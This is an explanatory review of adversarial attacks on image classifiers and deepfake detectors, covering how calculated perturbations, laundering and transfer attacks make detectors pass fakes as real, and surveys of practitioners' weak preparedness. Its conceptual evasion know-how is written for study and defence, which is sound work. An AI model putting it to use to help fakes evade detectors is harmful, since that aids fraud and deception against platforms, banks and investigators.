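# Adversarial attacks on deployed image classifiers and the reliability of deepfake detectors

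## Image classifiers, deepfake detectors and adversarial perturbations

An image classifier is a program that sorts images into categories, such as dog breeds or tumour types. A deepfake detector is usually an image classifier with two categories, real and synthetic. It scores how likely a picture or video frame is to be a deepfake. A deepfake is an image, video or audio recording made or altered with a generative model so that it passes for genuine. Social media companies, banks and criminal investigators have taken an interest in these detectors because people are poor at telling generated pictures from photographs.

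In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that they could make a network that recognises objects in photographs give a wrong answer by calculating changes to the image that were too small for a person to notice. Such a change is called an adversarial perturbation, and the changed image is an adversarial example. Using one against a trained model is an evasion attack, whereas in a poisoning attack the attacker corrupts the data from which the model learns. The obvious danger for a deepfake detector is that it will classify a perturbed fake as real.

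### From pixels to a verdict

A computer stores a colour image as three numbers per pixel, which give the strength of red, green and blue. A 224-by-224-pixel image, a common input size for classifiers, contains 150,528 numbers. The classifier multiplies and adds these numbers in many successive layers, using millions of adjustable weights (parameters), and outputs one number, the score.

*Ghosts Beneath Textures* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) defines a detector as a function f that gives an image x a score f(x) between 0 and 1. The detector classifies the image as AI-generated if f(x) is at or above a threshold τ, and as real if it is below. Whoever runs the detector chooses τ. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), an experiment with labels for AI-generated images in social media feeds, used 0.5. A platform could set a higher threshold to avoid wrongly accusing photographers, but it would then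 miss more fakes.

In a 2020 prank, a 17-year-old student invented a candidate for the US Congress, "Andrew Walz", and gave him a Twitter account with a portrait from a website of synthetic faces. Twitter verified the account. Carlini and Farid (2020), in *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks*, ran the portrait through a leading detector of the time, which scored it as 87% fake. They then added a perturbation invisible to viewers, and the same detector scored it as 99% real. The network computed both percentages, and no one has checked them against how often images with those scores are actually fake or real.

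Such a detector learns to separate real from synthetic images from labelled examples rather than written rules. Its developers collect images whose origin they know, run them through the network, measure how far the scores are from the correct labels, and repeatedly adjust the parameters to reduce the error. The detector in the Walz example started as a network for recognising everyday objects. Its developers retrained it on 720,000 images, half of them real and half from a single generator, ProGAN. They also blurred and compressed training images so that the network would not depend on details that ordinary processing destroys. The retrained detector worked on images from ten other generators not used in training, which surprised people in the field because earlier detectors had performed poorly on generators they had not been trained on.

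### The traces that detectors use

Much of the evidence that an image is fake is invisible to the eye. Many generators build a picture at low resolution and enlarge it in steps, filling in new pixels from their neighbours. This leaves a faint, regular dependence between adjacent pixels. It can show up more clearly in the image's frequency spectrum, which describes the picture as a sum of waves from coarse to fine. In *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026) tested several kinds of detector that use such evidence. One uses filters to isolate the fine-grained noise that forgery leaves. Another analyses the phase spectrum, which records how the waves line up, because enlarging and blending a forged face distorts it.

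Frequency evidence seems to be getting weaker as generators improve. Wang and colleagues averaged the spectra of 5,000 images from each of a range of generators. Some models that work from a text prompt or random noise left clear marks, but models that rework an existing picture left far weaker ones, and their spectra were much closer to those of real photographs.

Other detectors look for semantic inconsistencies, or faults in what the picture shows. Carlini and Farid list odd blinking, head poses that do not fit the face, missing physiological signals and mannerisms that do not belong to the person portrayed. Newer detectors take features from CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, and learn which combinations of content look suspicious. Carlini and Farid thought in 2020 that semantic evidence carried over to new data better than pixel traces did. Wang and colleagues found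 that the content-based detectors they tested did well on familiar material but unevenly on anything else, perhaps because they had learned quirks of their training sets. The two judgements do not directly contradict each other, since counting blinks and classifying CLIP features are very different methods, but detectors that use semantic evidence can clearly still fail on new data.

Reconstruction error is a cleverer idea. Many current image generators are latent diffusion models, which work on a compressed version of the picture. An encoder E does the compressing and a decoder D turns the finished result back into pixels; together they form an autoencoder. Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026), in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, describe how the detector AEROBLADE exploits this. It sends the image through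 the generator's own autoencoder and measures the distance between what went in and what came out:

Δ = d(x, D(E(x)))

An image generated by that decoder passes through the autoencoder almost unchanged, while a photograph comes back slightly distorted, so a low reconstruction error Δ points to a synthetic image. Plain backgrounds make Δ less reliable because they are easy to reconstruct whatever their origin. A successor called HFI therefore calculates the same error for a blurred copy and subtracts it, which leaves the part due to fine detail. Both methods work without training but need the right autoencoder, or one close to it. A detector with several autoencoders uses the smallest error.

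A related method, DIRE, reconstructs the image through the whole diffusion process and trains an ordinary classifier on the differences between the original and its reconstruction. *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (2026) states that DIRE works even on diffusion models not seen in training, but *Reduce the Artifacts Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) cautions that such methods can remain dependent on the model used for reconstruction.

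According to *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift*, people judge images mostly by meaning and physical plausibility, and they misjudge a large fraction of them. Experts do better but tend to mistake unusual human art for machine work. The best detectors make fewer errors on clean, familiar images because they pick up statistical patterns that people cannot see. If the evidence consists of tiny regularities in pixel values, an attacker can erase it with tiny changes to those values. Serrano and colleagues give this as the reason deepfake detection is especially vulnerable.

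### Measuring a detector's errors

Suppose a detector examines 1,000 synthetic images and 1,000 photographs, and flags 900 of the synthetic images and 50 of the photographs. Its true positive rate, the share of synthetic images that it flags, is 90%. Its false positive rate, the share of real images that it wrongly flags, is 5%. If the operator lowers the threshold for flagging an image, both rates rise or stay the same. The share of flagged images that are synthetic depends on both rates and on how common synthetic images are among those examined.

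Researchers often measure a detector's performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which does not depend on a single threshold. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen synthetic image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means guessing.

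Attacks routinely push a detector's AUC well below 0.5, which means that it ranks fakes as more genuine than photographs. This can happen because an attacker can keep lowering a fake's score after it falls below that of a typical photograph. The operator cannot fix this by reversing the verdicts, since fakes that nobody has tampered with still score high. A detector in use runs at one threshold, where its true positive rate can be poor even if its AUC is respectable. For some of their results, Carlini and Farid therefore fixed the false positive rate at 5%, which they considered generous given how rare synthetic images were at the time.

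The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs that the model misclassifies. It can overstate an attack's effect because it may include fakes that the detector would have missed anyway, so it should be reported with the error rate on unattacked images.

### The size of a perturbation and the attacker's knowledge

Let f(x) be the label the classifier predicts for an image x, not its score. An attacker who starts from an image x with the correct label y looks for an image x′ such that f(x′) ≠ y while the distance d(x, x′) stays within a budget ε. Which changes fit the budget depends on how distance is measured, and the literature uses several measures. The table applies them to two changes in a 224 × 224 image whose values run from 0 to 1. The smallest step that an ordinary image file can record is 1/255.

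| Measure | One pixel goes from black to white | Every value shifts by 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of changed values (ℓ0) | 3 | 150,528 |
| Euclidean size (ℓ2) | 1.73 | 1.52 |
| Largest change to any value (ℓ∞) | 1 | 0.004 |

The two changes are nearly equal in Euclidean size but differ greatly by the other measures. Calling a perturbation "small" therefore means little unless the measure is known, and Carlini and Farid concede that none of the measures tracks human vision exactly. Serrano and colleagues capped the largest change at 9/255 after looking at examples to see which changes went unnoticed. Demchenko and colleagues tried caps from 1/255 to 10/255.

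To find a perturbation efficiently, an attacker uses the gradient, which shows how much the score would rise or fall if each of the 150,528 input values went up slightly. Training uses the same mathematics to adjust the model's parameters instead of the image. The gradient also helps explain why such a small change is enough. Shifting one value by 1/255 barely moves the score, but when all 150,528 shift by that amount, each in the direction that lowers the score, the combined effect is, to a first approximation, about 590 times the average size of the slopes.

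In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters and can compute the gradient directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot see inside the model. One option is then to query it many times and learn from the scores, or only the labels, it returns. Another is a transfer attack, in which the attacker builds or downloads a substitute model, called a surrogate, and crafts adversarial examples against it in the hope that they also work on the target. Transfer attacks succeed often enough to worry researchers, because models trained for the same task tend to share weaknesses. Serrano and colleagues regard transfer as the realistic threat, on the grounds that white-box access is rare and heavy querying is often impractical. Wang and colleagues similarly assume that the attacker knows the common detector designs but not which one a platform runs, and receives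 no output from it.

Reconstruction-based detectors blur the distinction between white-box and black-box attacks. They rely on a generator's autoencoder, which anyone who made the fake on their own machine already has. Demchenko and colleagues point out that such an attacker has close to white-box access without ever interacting with the detector.

### Attacks, laundering and unfamiliar generators

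A detector can also miss a fake without an adversarial attack. Laundering is ordinary processing that weakens the traces a detector relies on. Budhkar, Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection*, note that generated images are commonly resized, compressed and re-encoded before they appear on a platform, and their tests include distortions like those of a screenshot. Someone may launder an image on purpose to hide its origin, but most people who forward a compressed image have no such intention. Neither case involves calculating changes to fool the detector.

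Detectors can also fail to generalise to new data, even when nobody has perturbed it. Serrano and colleagues trained five detectors on one well-known collection of face forgeries. The average AUC was 95.4% on further videos from the same collection, but 79.8% on a second collection that used a face-swapping method absent from the first. Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Content on Social Media with Multi-modal Language Models*, cite accuracies of 55.6% to 62.6% for ten published detectors on Chameleon, a set of highly realistic generated images.

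Researchers can tell these failures apart in the laboratory by testing a detector on several versions of the same fake. If the detector passes the untouched fake as real, it has failed to generalise. If it catches the untouched fake but misses a recompressed copy, the cause is laundering. If it withstands both recompression and random noise of the same size as the perturbation, but misses the copy with the calculated perturbation, the cause is adversarial. Resistance to one is weak evidence of resistance to another. The detector that Carlini and Farid attacked had an AUC of 0.97 on clean images and still exceeded 0.94 after blurring and compression, so it was robust to laundering, but its performance collapsed under calculated changes far less visible than a blur.

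These categories overlap in practice. Budhkar and colleagues calculate perturbations that account for the platform's processing, and confine them to bands like those that hold a meme's caption. Wang and colleagues also test fakes passed through a second generator, which redraws the picture and overwrites the original traces. This is deliberate evasion, but it does not use any detector's gradients. When an attack experiment uses a dataset that the target already handles badly, some of the attack's apparent success is due to the dataset.

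Outside the laboratory, the unaltered original is usually missing. A moderator who learns that a fake got through has only one file, of uncertain history, and often cannot tell why the detector missed it.

### Where detectors are in use

The best-documented case is in platform moderation. Yang and colleagues describe a detector at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, that runs on every post with more than 500 views, or millions of posts a day. It is a compact vision-language model that processes a post's text and images together. In Meta's tests, its precision (the share of flagged posts that really are AI-generated) was 0.886 and its recall (the true positive rate) was 0.853, so about one flag in nine was wrong and the detector missed about one AI-generated post in seven. These figures call for some caution because the labels came largely from keywords in the posts and their comments,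 such as "AI art" or the name of a generator, and people confirmed whole clusters at a time. A convincing fake that no commenter had identified could easily have counted as real.

In that deployment, Meta acted on each creator's combined results rather than on single verdicts. It identified creators who posted too much AI-generated material, exempted those with high engagement, and showed the rest less often to new and occasional users. Its newer policy applies to individual posts. *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Instagram announced on 2 December 2026 that it would stop recommending any unlabeled, realistic AI-generated content it detects. The company admitted that "our systems may not always get this right". *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) adds that Facebook is doing the same,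 and that creators receive a notice and can add the label or ask for a review.

Detectors are only part of how platforms identify such material. In *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) collected the published policies of 40 social media platforms in spring 2025 and found that just over two-thirds explicitly address AI-generated content. Disclosure is among the most common measures. Platforms can base labels on metadata, a record of origin that many generators write into the file. Users can easily remove the metadata, and some generators never add it, so Pinterest checks an image's metadata and also runs its own classifiers.

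Fraudsters may present synthetic faces to banks during identity checks. Liang (2026), in *Hong Kong banks test AI deepfake detection in HKMA sandbox*, reports on trials supervised by the city's banking regulator, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority. Ping An reported detection accuracy above 96%, and HSBC tested defences against fraud. Because these were supervised trials, they are evidence of serious interest more than of routine use. An accuracy figure also combines missed fakes with wrongly rejected customers, which harm a bank in very different ways.

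Newsrooms' use of detectors is harder to document. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, a Facebook page posing as a news source published a video of ruined buildings in Haifa that drew more than 700,000 views. *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026), a ruling by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, reports that fact-checkers at the news agency Agence France-Presse had identified a very similar video as AI-generated. The Board's summary does not name any tool. However, Meta told the Board that it accepts findings from news and fact-checking organisations that can give a technical basis for them, such as a detection model's result or a forensic expert's conclusion.

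In November 2026 OpenAI announced a classifier to help investigators of child sexual abuse separate images of real children from synthetic ones, free to vetted organisations, according to gen-ai.news' *OpenAI wants to stop deepfakes from overwhelming child abuse tiplines* (2026). In this forensic work, the worse mistake may well be marking a real photograph as synthetic, the reverse of the one platforms fear, because investigators could then put aside the case of a child who needs help.

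These uses differ from the typical experiment, in which a researcher picks the detector, gives it the perturbed file directly and counts one verdict per image. Platforms recompress the images they receive, and Meta's deployed system combined many verdicts before acting. An investigator may have only one image, with no other verdicts to combine. Real attackers also have easier options than calculating a perturbation, and may never need one if the detector does not detect images from their generator. It is therefore unclear whether laboratory attacks make detectors unreliable in use.

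## What practitioners report about attacks on their systems

Since about 2020, several research groups have asked people who run machine learning systems whether anyone has attacked them. The groups learned much more about how poorly prepared organisations are than about how often attacks happen. Their results contain no clear account of an attacker calculating a perturbation to fool a deployed image classifier.

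### Fears and preparedness in 2020

Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed 28 organisations about how they protect their models (*Adversarial Machine Learning*, 2020). They left out start-ups and chose organisations with fairly mature machine learning. Eighteen had more than 1,000 employees. Most of the 28 worked in fields such as cybersecurity, healthcare and government, where one would expect above-average caution. At each organisation, the researchers interviewed the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security, who were sometimes the same person.

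Of 28 organisations asked whether they secured their machine learning systems, 22 said that they did not, and that they lacked the right tools and wanted guidance. Three government organisations gave no satisfactory answer. Only five organisations had a working knowledge of adversarial attacks, and only six were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst thought that adversarial machine learning "looks futuristic" and was busy with targeted phishing emails and malware.

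The paper gives two different figures for the organisations that lacked the right tools, 25 of 28 in its introduction and 22 of 25 in its findings. The higher figure may count the three government organisations as unprepared, or it may be an error. The share is between 79% and 89% on any of these readings, so the discrepancy does not change the conclusion.

The researchers also asked which single attack would harm each organisation most. Poisoning came first with ten mentions, followed by model stealing (copying a model by querying it) with six. Adversarial examples got two mentions, and adversarial objects in the physical world got none. The mentions add up to 29, although each of the 28 organisations could choose only one attack. The paper's table of organisation types also adds up to 29, so the researchers may have counted one organisation twice, but one extra mention would not change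 the order.

That ranking measures fear of damage, not experience of attacks. Siva Kumar and colleagues suspect that Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users had taught to post abuse, partly explains poisoning's place in it. They also note that none of the organisations had products like cars or drones, which might explain the lack of interest in physical attacks. A bank that worries mainly about customer data has little reason to rank evasion first, but a company whose product classifies files from strangers might well rank it higher. Five years later, a literature review in *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (Appel, 2025) still found that most research on attacks concerned evasion, while practitioners worried more about poisoning and theft.

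Many of the security analysts Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed assumed that the algorithms in popular toolkits such as TensorFlow and PyTorch were secure against manipulation. Ten organisations rented machine learning as a service from a cloud provider, and one respondent expected the provider to supply robust algorithms. Adversarial examples can easily fool even a correctly programmed network, so these beliefs are mistaken, though they would be reasonable for ordinary software, where large companies test their libraries for security holes.

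Boenisch, Battis and colleagues (2021) surveyed individual practitioners online for *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems*. Between July and October 2020, 1,471 people followed the link and 94 finished the questionnaire, of whom 83 remained after the researchers excluded students. Of these, 24% had never heard of any of four attacks, including evasion and poisoning, even though the questionnaire explained each one. Yet 65% of respondents called the security of their models important or very important.

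The researchers combined familiarity with attacks and defences into an awareness score, from 0 for the least aware respondent to 1 for the most aware. The score had no measurable relationship with how important people considered security or with their level of education, but it rose moderately with years of experience in machine learning (a correlation of 0.36). Although images are the classic material of adversarial examples, working with them apparently did not make people much more aware of attacks. People who worked with images averaged 0.41, compared with 0.39 for video and 0.50 for audio.

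Boenisch and colleagues recruited unpaid respondents through social media and their own institutions. They acknowledged that this would probably attract people interested in security, so awareness across the profession may have been even lower than among the respondents. The invitation also stated the subject, which may have encouraged respondents to call it important.

### Attacks that practitioners have met

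*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) reports on anonymous questionnaires from 139 practitioners, whose organisations were in at least 26 countries. Twenty-four respondents, or 17.3%, had encountered at least one circumvention of an AI system or workflow (the paper's discussion gives 16%, without explanation). Eight had seen more than four. The 24 respondents' descriptions suggest a less substantial problem than these figures do.

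| What respondents described | Replies |
|---|---|
| Evasion | 3 |
| Poisoning | 2 |
| Data breach | 6 |
| Other security incident, such as a botnet or stolen computing power | 4 |
| Nothing, or too little to classify | 9 |

Only five of the 139, or 3.6%, thus described an attack on machine learning. One of the three evasion reports came from human resources, where users were spamming a system to improve their job search. The other two, the only reports involving image classifiers, concerned image recognition errors that had led to dangerous route planning in autonomous vehicles. Both respondents doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. If nobody had, the errors were ordinary model mistakes and the survey contains only one case of evasion, the recruitment spam, which is much simpler than a gradient-based attack.

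One of the two poisoning reports was vague. The other described how employees of a partner company, hired to label training data, felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work.

One respondent described a more relevant case elsewhere in the questionnaire, in an answer about a different attack. Their organisation ran models that identify abuse and spam, and had watched users try out different comments to learn what would trigger them. The users then shared what they had learned so that others could get past the filters. Grosse and colleagues did not include this in their count of five, although it was effectively a black-box evasion attack, carried out by hand against a classifier meant to catch unwanted content. The count evidently missed some attacks because respondents did not think of them when asked about circumventions.

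An earlier set of interviews also suggests that attackers use simple methods. For *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (2022), Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues interviewed 15 people at European companies with fewer than 200 employees. One participant, who worked in cybersecurity, had seen "plenty of cases" of intentional circumvention, in which common criminals committed semi-automated fraud by exploiting gaps in the AI or the processes around it. The participant had not yet seen a systematic, scientific approach, and thought the criminals probably didn't know that researchers had a name for what they were doing.

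This is only one person's account, but it suggests a reason surveys find so little adversarial machine learning. A fraudster who finds by trial and error that a certain kind of picture gets through has evaded the classifier. Neither the fraudster nor the victim is likely to call the picture an adversarial example, and it may contain no perturbation in the technical sense.

### Reasons to worry about evasion, or not to

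Grosse and colleagues also described evasion in two sentences, without naming it, and asked respondents why it was or was not relevant to them. Two researchers sorted the free-text answers. The most common argument for relevance was damage to the model's performance, with 11 mentions. Harm to decisions, ease of attack and difficulty of defence had four each. Six answers described evasion as relevant but not as a security matter. One suggested that it might be overfitting, an ordinary training fault in which a model learns its examples too closely.

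By contrast, respondents said in 11 answers that an attacker could not get at the input data, in ten that the attack did not apply to their use of machine learning, and in seven that nobody would have enough motive. One company that analysed podcasts pointed out that several distributors stored its audio, so an attacker would have to corrupt the files at more than one of them. In five answers, respondents discussed training data, apparently confusing evasion with poisoning.

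Some of these reasons are sound. A factory that photographs its own parts with its own cameras, for example, has little to fear from doctored images. But the three most common reasons would be poor ones for neglecting evasion in a deepfake detector on a social media platform. The person who posts the fake supplies the input, the system's whole purpose is to separate fakes from genuine material, and anyone who profits from the deception has a motive to evade detection. A bank that checks a customer's face by video is in much the same position. Some of the same researchers later surveyed 271 practitioners on a separate question, how much an outsider can learn about the model.

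About half of respondents (49.6%) rated the likelihood of an attack on their AI systems in the next 12 months as low or very low, and 17.2% rated it as high or very high. The 15 respondents from IT security firms considered evasion more relevant than the rest did. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large in about one survey in 50 (p = 0.02). The security respondents were also more concerned about backdoors, a form of poisoning that makes a model produce wrong outputs when its input contains a chosen pattern, and about attacks that reveal whether a given record was in the training data.

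The exact figure deserves little weight because the group had only fifteen people and the researchers tested several threats. The direction still makes sense, since IT security firms deal with opponents who adapt. One respondent who used AI for security wrote that tampering with the training data was "one of the best ways for attackers to evade the system".

Greater concern was not associated with more experience of attacks. An organisation's type, its size and how long it had used machine learning did not predict whether a respondent had encountered a circumvention. However, there were only 24 positive answers, most of them not about machine learning, so the survey could easily have missed a real difference. Knowledge was more closely associated with concern. The 40 respondents who said they knew about attacks on machine learning took them more seriously and had more protective measures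 in place. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether these respondents were worried because of what they knew or had read about the subject because they were already worried.

### Models inside workflows

The interviews by Bieringer and colleagues help to explain these answers. The researchers asked each participant to draw a machine learning project on a digital whiteboard and mark where something could go wrong. They then described several attacks and let the participant add to the drawing. (The paper dates the interviews to 2019 but also says that the COVID-19 pandemic forced them online, so 2020 is more likely.)

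Participants often conflated machine learning security with ordinary computer security. One started out discussing evasion and ended up discussing the keys that control access to the system. Another thought a poisoning attack would require breaching Google's cloud infrastructure, although the attack would work through data that users upload. Both pictured a break-in. An evasion attack does not require one, because the attacker submits an unusual file through the same interface as every other user.

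The same confusion probably accounts for some of the data breaches and botnets reported in the survey by Grosse and colleagues. It also leads people who think of an attack as a break-in to rely on passwords and encryption, which do nothing to stop a detector from misjudging a picture that it receives in the normal way.

The other main finding is that participants often described the model as one part of a larger workflow. Eleven of the 15 presented their projects as a sequence of steps, six mentioned several models or pipelines, and five described the larger system around them. Laboratory studies usually attack one model in isolation, but in a workflow the attacker has to change the final result of the whole system. For example, Meta's deployed detector acted on a creator's combined results, so one perturbed image that passed as real would have changed little.

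A longer workflow can also give an attacker more to exploit. The fraudsters in the cybersecurity participant's account used gaps in the processes as well as in the AI. But some participants had protections without knowing it. Three had people checking data or results for reasons unrelated to attacks, and those checks would make an attack harder. An operator's ignorance of adversarial examples therefore doesn't reliably indicate how easy the system is to fool.

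Seven of the 15 participants doubted that attackers would have the motive or the ability, and four considered the threat someone else's responsibility. One participant in computer vision ran an image-upload service and thought that some users might "try to get around something". The company had not observed much of this, so it was "not really a concern". That is a sensible way to set priorities if the company would notice successful attempts, but otherwise, having observed few is very weak evidence that few occur.

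### Why organisations deploy few defences

Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, studied why defences are seldom used in practice. They recruited 21 data scientists and engineers through the freelance marketplace Upwork and interviewed them for 80 minutes on average. The job offer did not mention security, to avoid attracting people who already cared about it. Nearly half of the participants had not heard of adversarial machine learning, and only one had implemented a defence.

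Practitioners had little incentive at work to learn about attacks on models. They learned new methods because a project, a compliance rule or a degree required it, and these requirements almost never included such attacks. Company security training covered passwords and phishing. Several found research papers on the subject hard to understand or apply, and others had come across it only by chance in a podcast or a blog post.

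The exception was a participant who worked on defence intelligence and had to consider attacks as part of the job. "We see it all the time," this participant said, while to many other engineers the subject "sounds like a boogeyman". Even in this field, clients did not usually ask for protection, and the team had to persuade its data suppliers that the danger was real.

Participants also lacked the means to assess their risk. They measured accuracy and similar metrics before releasing a model, but only one tested it against attacks, and none monitored a running model for attacks. One data scientist challenged colleagues to break the model with any input. This is a good way to find odd cases that a model gets wrong, but it is unlikely to find a perturbation that requires a gradient, because nobody would guess the right change to thousands of pixel values.

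Misunderstandings about how attacks work made practitioners' assessments of the risk worse. One participant's company offered its models through an interface that outsiders could query. An attacker could have created adversarial examples through that interface or prepared them on a surrogate model, but the participant believed this would require deep access to the company's servers.

Finally, it was unclear who was responsible for protecting the systems against attacks. The people who collected the data, those who trained the models and the security staff often worked separately and knew little about each other's precautions. Participants variously assigned responsibility to security programmers, web developers or the company's owner. One said that "nobody cares about this" at the companies where they had worked. Boenisch and colleagues had likewise found companies of every size where no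 one was responsible for the security of models. Siva Kumar and colleagues had proposed borrowing remedies from secure software development, but these require someone responsible for applying them.

People who accepted the need for a defence had to weigh it against deadlines, budgets and accuracy. The participant in defence intelligence estimated that adequate protection would take three or four expensive specialists and millions of dollars a year. Another explained that a bank would not accept a less accurate model because errors cost it money. Others thought customers would tolerate some loss of accuracy if the threat were serious enough, but few of them were in a position to judge how serious it was.

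Mink and colleagues set out to identify obstacles, not to measure how common each one is. Upwork freelancers are also an unusual group who may see less of a company's security work than permanent employees do, so some of the defences they believed absent may have existed in another department. Still, the three obstacles are connected. A developer without training does not think of testing for attacks, so the company has no evidence of a problem, and without that evidence a manager is unlikely to assign anyone to solve it.

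### Surveys since 2024

Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 professionals for *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*. They recruited some of the participants at a conference in 2023, so the answers may be older than the publication date suggests. Five of the 12 had encountered security vulnerabilities in machine learning projects, though these vulnerabilities may not have been exploited. Eight participants with experience of neural networks chose the attack they thought most fitting. Five picked poisoning, two picked manipulated inputs and one picked reverse engineering.

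Poisoning ranked first, as it had in 2020, but a sample of 12 people is too small to show whether the profession has changed. Some of the paper's percentages also do not fit that sample. For example, it reports that about 95% of participants had worked with machine learning algorithms, which would be 11.4 people.

Larger surveys ask broader questions. For its *AI Cyber Security Survey* (2024), the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology commissioned telephone interviews with 350 businesses that used AI or planned to. Interviewers asked for the person responsible for cyber security. Of the 239 businesses already using AI, 47% said they had no security practices specifically for it, and another 13% were unsure. The businesses without such practices, or with no plans for them, most often said that they had not considered the matter or did not know enough about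 it (14%), or that they did not use AI for anything sensitive (14%).

Only 3% of the businesses called completed the survey, and DSIT warns that the results do not represent British business as a whole. The survey also covered many kinds of AI. ChatGPT was the most common product, and 88 of the 350 businesses used AI that processes or generates images. A company that uses AI only to write emails may reasonably have no plan against adversarial examples.

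DSIT covered the subject again in its general survey of cyber security, *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), with fieldwork between August and December 2025. A summary for businesses, *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025/26* (2026), reports that only 24% had measures to manage the associated risks. A commentator quoted in Business Chief's *Cyber Breaches Survey* said that three in four businesses exploring AI have no security framework for it. The two government surveys used different samples and questions, so the figures do not show that preparedness fell after 2024. They do suggest that the gap seen in 2020 has not closed, at least among ordinary businesses.

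The 15 people interviewed for *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) were more aware of the problem. Some felt that security was not keeping up with the technology. One complained that the current ISO standards, which are used internationally to certify companies' security, do not address threats specific to AI. Three thought existing security measures could help make at least part of their AI robust. One interviewee said that customers had started to ask more about security, but that the company's models and security systems had not changed.

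### What self-reports can show

Self-reports are fairly good evidence of preparedness, because people generally know whether they have tested a model against attacks or assigned someone to protect it. The studies also used different methods and samples, and nearly all found that most respondents had done little.

Practitioners' reports are much weaker evidence of how often attacks occur. A respondent can report an attack only after noticing that the model made a mistake, recognising that someone caused it, and deciding to tell a researcher. Suppose attackers had evaded the models of 40 in every 100 organisations, one victim in ten noticed, and half of those recognised the cause. Researchers would then hear of two cases per 100 organisations, about the share of evasion reports that Grosse and colleagues obtained. They would get the same result if only two organisations had been attacked and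 both had noticed, and nothing else in the survey distinguishes the two situations.

Evasion is especially easy to overlook. Mink and colleagues point out that ordinary monitoring may detect attacks that noticeably reduce a model's accuracy or involve many queries, but can miss subtler ones. An operator can calculate a running detector's accuracy only by knowing which images were fake. If a perturbed fake passes as genuine and nobody complains, it will appear in the records as a correct decision.

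Respondents may also report an attack on an AI system when none occurred. They may mistake a benign failure for an attack, as with the autonomous vehicles, or report a stolen database as a circumvention of AI. One participant in the survey by Grosse and colleagues described "something kind of like a poisoning attack" in which a very common family of malware had dominated the training data and made the model worse, but the cause was a badly configured filter. Telling such cases apart from attacks takes an investigation, and a questionnaire allows only a sentence or two of explanation. Records of individual incidents can be more informative because someone has usually examined the evidence.

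Recruitment also distorts the results. Grosse and colleagues contacted people through professional communities, including one for a toolkit that tests models against attacks, whose members may be more alert to attacks than most. But up to 35 respondents were academics without industry experience, who would have had less opportunity to see an attack. Even if the sample had been random, which it was not, three cases among 139 people would be compatible with a true share from about 0.5% to 6%.

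Large technology companies may be the most serious omission. Bieringer and colleagues approached two multinationals, and both declined after internal risk assessments. Companies that run classifiers for millions of users have the most attackers and the best records, but they also have the strongest reasons not to disclose either.

### Whether the findings apply to deepfake detectors

None of the studies identifies a maker or operator of deepfake detectors among its participants. The nearest matches are as follows.

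| Study | Sample | Participants closest to deepfake detection |
|---|---|---|
| Siva Kumar and colleagues | 28 organisations | Cybersecurity organisations, and one in social media analytics |
| Boenisch and colleagues | 83 practitioners | People who work with images or video |
| Grosse and colleagues | 139 practitioners | 15 in IT security and about eight in computer vision |
| Bieringer and colleagues | 15 practitioners | Two in computer vision, and several in cybersecurity |
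| Mink and colleagues | 21 practitioners | Two who classify photographs, for maintenance and for mapping |
| Kakkad and colleagues | 12 professionals | Seven familiar with convolutional networks, a common type of image classifier |

Mink and colleagues list what each participant worked on, except for one who did not disclose it, and deepfake detection is not on the list. The other samples probably did not include anyone working on it either, although broad categories such as "IT security" could include a company that sells detectors. Applying any of these results to deepfake detectors is therefore an inference.

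The overall figures probably understate how often deepfake detectors are attacked. Most of the systems in these samples forecast sales, transcribe calls or perform other tasks that few outsiders would want to sabotage. A deepfake detector has motivated opponents because it is built to stop people who want a fake to pass as genuine. The respondents who described deliberate opposition were in comparable positions. They were the operator of abuse filters, the cybersecurity participant who had seen fraud, and the participant in defence intelligence. Three people are too few to establish a rate, but their accounts give some reason to expect more attempts against detectors than against the average model. Judging by the first two accounts, many of those attempts would be trial and error.

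Preparedness is harder to infer. People who build detectors presumably think about evasion more than people who forecast sales, but they may concentrate on new generators and recompressed images and neglect calculated perturbations. A bank or newsroom that buys a detector is closer to the organisations in these surveys. Like the cloud customers in 2020, it may assume that the supplier has dealt with the problem, and it may be unable to check. Participants in *Trust and Transparency in AI*, for example, could not assure their own clients that their AI systems were secure, because their vendors had given them no such assurance.

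## How much access outsiders have to deployed models

In the survey of 139 practitioners, the most common reason for dismissing evasion was that an attacker could not access the model's input. To find out how often outsiders have such access, some of the same researchers later asked 271 people who work with AI what third parties can reach (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*).

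### What third parties can reach

The anonymous survey ran from April to July 2023. Each respondent chose one project and stated whether third parties, meaning anyone at all, could access its training data and parameters, and how many of the model's outputs they could see or request. Access for employees and clients was a separate level, so a model that only paying customers can use may not appear as open.

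| What third parties could reach | Share of the 271 |
|---|---|
| Submit inputs and see outputs | 32.8% |
| Nothing | 25.1% |
| Submit inputs only | 7.4% |
| Everything except the parameters | 2.6% |
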